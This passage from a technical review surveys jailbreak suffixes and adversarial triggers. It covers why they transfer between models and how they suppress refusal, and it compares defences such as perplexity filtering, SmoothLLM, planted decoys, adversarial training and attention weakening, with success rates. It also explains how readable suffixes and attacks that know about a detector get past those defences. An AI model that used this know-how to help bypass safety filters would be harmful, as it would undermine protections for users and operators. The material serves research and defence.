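Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similar models share more weaknesses. They used 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which form 380 ordered pairs, and 10,329 prompts made by applying 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests. To compare two models, they ran 10,000 harmless instructions through both. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in each model and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Rotating a model's representations does not change this measure either, so it does not conflict with the results for soft prompts.

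Prompts that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another if the two models were similar. High similarity looks sufficient for transfer but not necessary, since no highly similar pair had weak transfer and some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. However, the most similar models often come from the same developer and may share safety data as well as representations.

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. In three pairs of models from different families, this increased the similarity, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks on the imitating model, including GCG suffixes, then transferred better to the model it imitated, although it had not been trained on that model's answers to harmful requests. This is good evidence that something learned from ordinary answers affects transfer, but it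 does not prove that the measured similarity is the cause, because imitation changes many things at once. Similarity also levelled off early in training, and the gains in transfer did not follow the same pattern.

*One Leak Away* (2025), which studied models fine-tuned from a common original, supports the same conclusion. It used the original model's internal activations to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that had not been used to build the predictor. For versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, predictions based on activations from roughly the fifteenth layer onward were right about 75% of the time. Like the comparison of 380 pairs, this result is a correlation.

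### Which explanations fit together

The attention and refusal accounts probably describe two steps of one process. The suffix draws attention away from the harmful request at the last tokens, so less information about the request reaches them, and their activations no longer point towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues observed both steps together, but only for a single suffix. The two larger studies each measured one step, in different models. If the combined account is right, suffixes with high dominance scores should also push activations strongly away from the refusal direction, and blocking attention to those suffixes should make the activations point towards refusal again. Neither study reports this comparison.

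The data-pattern account doesn't compete with these explanations, because it covers different models. A film-review or sentence-pair classifier has no refusal to suppress, and its triggers can work because certain words appeared with certain labels in the training data. Type matching is a similar learned shortcut. The geometry hypothesis is compatible with all of these accounts, but mostly because it is vague about mechanism. It concerns where a trigger's representation lies, and nearly any successful trigger would have to produce a representation similar to that of some text with the desired effect.

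The accounts differ more in how researchers tested them. Researchers intervened by adding high-PMI words, cutting questions down to one word, blocking attention and removing the refusal direction, and each intervention had a large effect. The evidence for the geometry hypothesis is entirely correlational, as is most of the evidence on why some suffixes are more universal than others. The few interventions on that second question had modest or uneven effects. The imitation experiment is the main causal evidence on transfer between models, and it covers three pairs.

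## Detecting triggers and hardening models against them

Most defences rely on a property that distinguishes triggers from ordinary text, such as improbable wording or an unusual share of the model's attention. They miss triggers that lack this property and may flag harmless text that has it. A useful test therefore measures both how many triggers a defence stops and how much it hinders ordinary users.

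### Perplexity filters

Nobody is likely to write "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a film review. A perplexity filter looks for such strings by running a language model over the input and checking how much probability it gives to each token. For a text of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

If three ordinary tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Three trigger tokens might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, for a perplexity of 1,000. Over all six tokens, the perplexity is only about 63 because the ordinary ones bring down the average. Some filters therefore score short windows of text separately.

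*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 harmful requests with GCG suffixes. All the requests whose suffix had changed from the search's starting string scored above 200, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. A classifier that also used the prompt's length did better, since a GCG suffix makes a prompt longer. It caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test set, but none of 23 attacks written by people.

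In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that flags any prompt with a higher perplexity than every harmful request without a suffix. On each of five chat models, at most 1% of requests with a GCG suffix passed the filter. It also stopped 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, or 8.9% when it checked ten-token windows. The researchers consider these rates too high for outright blocking and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence.

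Jain and colleagues also tried a search that favoured probable text. Its triggers usually passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and favouring probable text more strongly made the attack useless. They attributed this to the weakness of the text searches available at the time, and warned that these searches might improve quickly.

The next month, *AutoDAN* (2023), unrelated to the rewriting method of the same name in the 13-model study, introduced a better search that produces readable suffixes. Their perplexity is 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts, so a filter would have to reject over 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports universal suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*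 (2025) reports that, for instructions hidden in emails, a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks but poorly on readable ones.

Deleting improbable words instead of rejecting the whole input has a similar weakness. *LinkPrompt* found that deletion usually protected classifiers less against its natural-sounding triggers than against earlier ones, and greatly reduced their accuracy.

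Another kind of detector relies on triggers transferring imperfectly between models. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs two safety classifiers on the same prompt and flags it when their scores disagree. One pair flagged 37 of 49 prompts with GCG suffixes but only 6 of 49 with random tokens of the same length, so it was not just reacting to gibberish. Only three of the six pairs tested reliably separated the two kinds of suffix, and a trigger that misled both classifiers equally would go undetected.

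### Comparing altered copies

Changing a small part of an optimised sequence often stops it from working. Liu and colleagues found that shuffling their universal suffixes removed the whole effect. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this fragility as a defence. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge then labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and the user receives a reply with the majority label.

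Suppose a suffix has a 20% chance of surviving the changes in each copy, independently of the other copies. Its chance of surviving in a majority of copies is 5.8% with five copies and 1.2% with eleven. If the chance per copy is instead 80%, a majority vote among five copies raises the attack's chance of success to 94%.

Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters replaced in each, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. With eight or more copies, both were below 1%. Each suffix was built for a single request, so the rates may differ for universal suffixes.

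The changes also reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

The other drawback is the extra computation. Robey and colleagues note that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to build a suffix, while their defence needs at most about 20 per prompt. This comparison is misleading for universal triggers, because the attacker runs the search once, while the operator runs the defence on every message, harmless or not. With ten copies per message, the operator has used as many queries as the attacker after 25,600 messages.

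*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), also called *Snare*, tested these defences side by side on 100 harmful requests. The table gives success rates on Vicuna 13B for GCG and for the AutoDAN that rewrites readable prompts. WildGuard is a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests and replies. The delays are averages over three models and five attacks.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | Added delay |
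|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 49% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 9% | 49% | 0.09 s |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 46% | 38.8 s |
| WildGuard, checking the request | 0% | 0% | 2.3 s |
| WildGuard, checking the reply | 3% | 0% | 2.2 s |

Perplexity filtering and SmoothLLM work well against GCG but hardly affect the readable attack. WildGuard stops both attacks because it checks for harmful content, whatever the trigger looks like. It would therefore not help a film-review classifier or a model like Jev, where neither the input nor the output has to be harmful. Llama Guard, which also checks for harmful content, only halved the average attack success rate in the same tests.

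Other defences rewrite the prompt once instead of comparing copies. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%, and a readable trigger that works through its meaning could survive it.

They also tried splitting words into unusual tokens, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying". This lowered the success rate on Vicuna only to 52%, and raised the rate for harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%, so the model's refusals evidently depend on ordinary tokenization too. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also considers character changes too damaging to ordinary performance, and proposes changes that preserve meaning.

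### Planted decoys

A trigger search follows the loss downhill, so a defender can prepare a place for it to end up. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, do this for text classifiers in three steps:

1. For each label, choose decoy words that push the classifier strongly towards that label. Decoys for the same label should have similar embeddings, and those for different labels should be far apart.
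2. Add the decoys to some training texts that have other labels, mark these copies with the decoy's label, and train the classifier on them along with the normal data. In one example, negative reviews that start with "queen gambit" count as positive.
3. Train a second network to recognise, from the classifier's last layer, when an input contains a decoy or something similar.

A search for a trigger that causes a "positive" prediction should then find the decoy or a close neighbour, which the second network can detect. The table shows the share of triggers detected on BERT-based classifiers. The "evasive" search is designed to skip the most attractive candidates.

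| Texts | Ordinary search, one decoy per label | Ordinary search, five decoys | Evasive search, one decoy | Evasive search, five decoys | False alarms, five decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 84.0% | 100% | 50.7% | 85.3% | 4.0% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 83.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 100% | 100% | 41.0% | 100% | 6.2% |
| News stories | 78.7% | 95.4% | 40.7% | 94.0% | 0.1% |

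Five decoys also caught 96% to 100% of the triggers that the ordinary search produced on two older types of network, though false alarms reached 11% in one case. Le and colleagues report that accuracy on clean text changed by no more than about one point.

A simpler defence, which attacks the classifier several times and trains a detector on the triggers it finds, did nearly as well on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, SST, it caught only 37% to 68%, probably because that classifier has many weaknesses and a few attacks do not find them all.

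Detection fell sharply when the attacker could see the detector and search for triggers that avoided it, no matter how many decoys the classifier had. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) found triggers whose internal features resemble those of ordinary texts, so they don't activate the decoys. Decoys also carry a risk, because the defender has taught the classifier to give wrong labels. If the detector misses a decoy, the defended classifier may be easier to fool than the original.

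Du and colleagues extended the idea to chat models. They train a small set of extra weights so that a list of rare tokens looks attractive to a suffix search but seldom leads to a harmful answer. Across five attacks and three models, they report that the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%. (The abstract says below 0.01%, apparently misreading a share of 0.01 as a percentage.)

This 1% excludes harmful answers to suffixes that contained a listed token, because the researchers count those attacks as traceable. The models gave 124 harmful answers in 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, and 109 of those answers were to traceable suffixes. Identifying an attacker may be useful, but the model has still given the harmful answer. The rule for setting the threshold also allows up to a fifth of ordinary prompts to contain a listed token, so a service that blocked every prompt containing one could block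 many harmless ones.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds triggers to training examples but keeps the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the triggers. Arockiaraj and colleagues trained a film review classifier this way for 100 rounds, which took about two hours. After each round, they searched for triggers that worked against the current classifier, added them to reviews and trained it again.

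The paper's abstract reports that accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48, but the 0.12 seems to come from a separate experiment with readable triggers. In the table for the defence, accuracy on negative reviews rose from 3.0% to 48.8% with a trigger and from 82.5% to 83.9% without one. This was the best of three settings. The other two, which kept the original reviews in the training data, both reached 32.9% under attack and lost about four points on clean reviews.

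These figures cover only negative reviews, which the triggers were meant to make the classifier label as positive. A classifier that had become more likely to label any review as negative would improve on both measures. Accuracy on positive reviews would show whether this happened, but the published tables do not include it for the retrained classifiers.

The study also doesn't make clear whether the final 48.8% accuracy comes from a new search against the finished classifier. If so, newly searched triggers still work, since the classifier gets over half of the negative reviews wrong. Otherwise, a new search might lower the accuracy further.

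Adversarial training is hard to apply to chat models, mainly because a single GCG suffix can take hours to build and training would need a great many. Jain and colleagues instead trained on harmful prompts written by people. Suffixes still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time, compared with 96% without this training. The models already answered about nine in ten harmful requests without a suffix, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that normally refuse. It does suggest that training on human-written attacks does not automatically protect against optimised ones.

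### Weakening the strongest attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence on their finding that GCG suffixes dominate the last template tokens before the reply. The defence ranks the contributions from the user's message to those tokens by attention weight and scales the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. It needs access to the model's internals but doesn't require retraining or knowing whether the message contains a suffix.

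The researchers tested it on about 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and AlpacaEval measures the quality of answers to ordinary instructions.

| Model | Attack success | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7% → 55.7% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5% → 56.9% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% |

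The downside is small relative to the benefit, although nearly a quarter of the attacks still succeed on Llama. The defence would probably do less against hand-written jailbreaks, which dominate the template tokens less than GCG suffixes do. It could also miss a trigger that spreads its influence over many weaker links. These results come only from suffixes built on the undefended models, so it is unknown whether a search against the defended models would find such triggers.

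### Testing against new triggers

A trigger is optimised for one version of a model, and the results on fine-tuned copies and different random seeds suggest that almost any change to the model can weaken the trigger. A defence that changes the model may therefore stop old triggers without removing the weakness they exploit. One useful control is to retrain the model for just as long on ordinary data and check whether the old triggers fail anyway. A more direct test is to search for new triggers with the defence in place.

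*The Attacker Moves Second*, an evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A defence that withstands one new search method may still fail against a better one, as perplexity filters did.

The size of the test matters as well. Du and colleagues ran GCG against their defended Qwen model and let the attacker exclude every listed token. None of the attacks succeeded, but with only 25 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended model.
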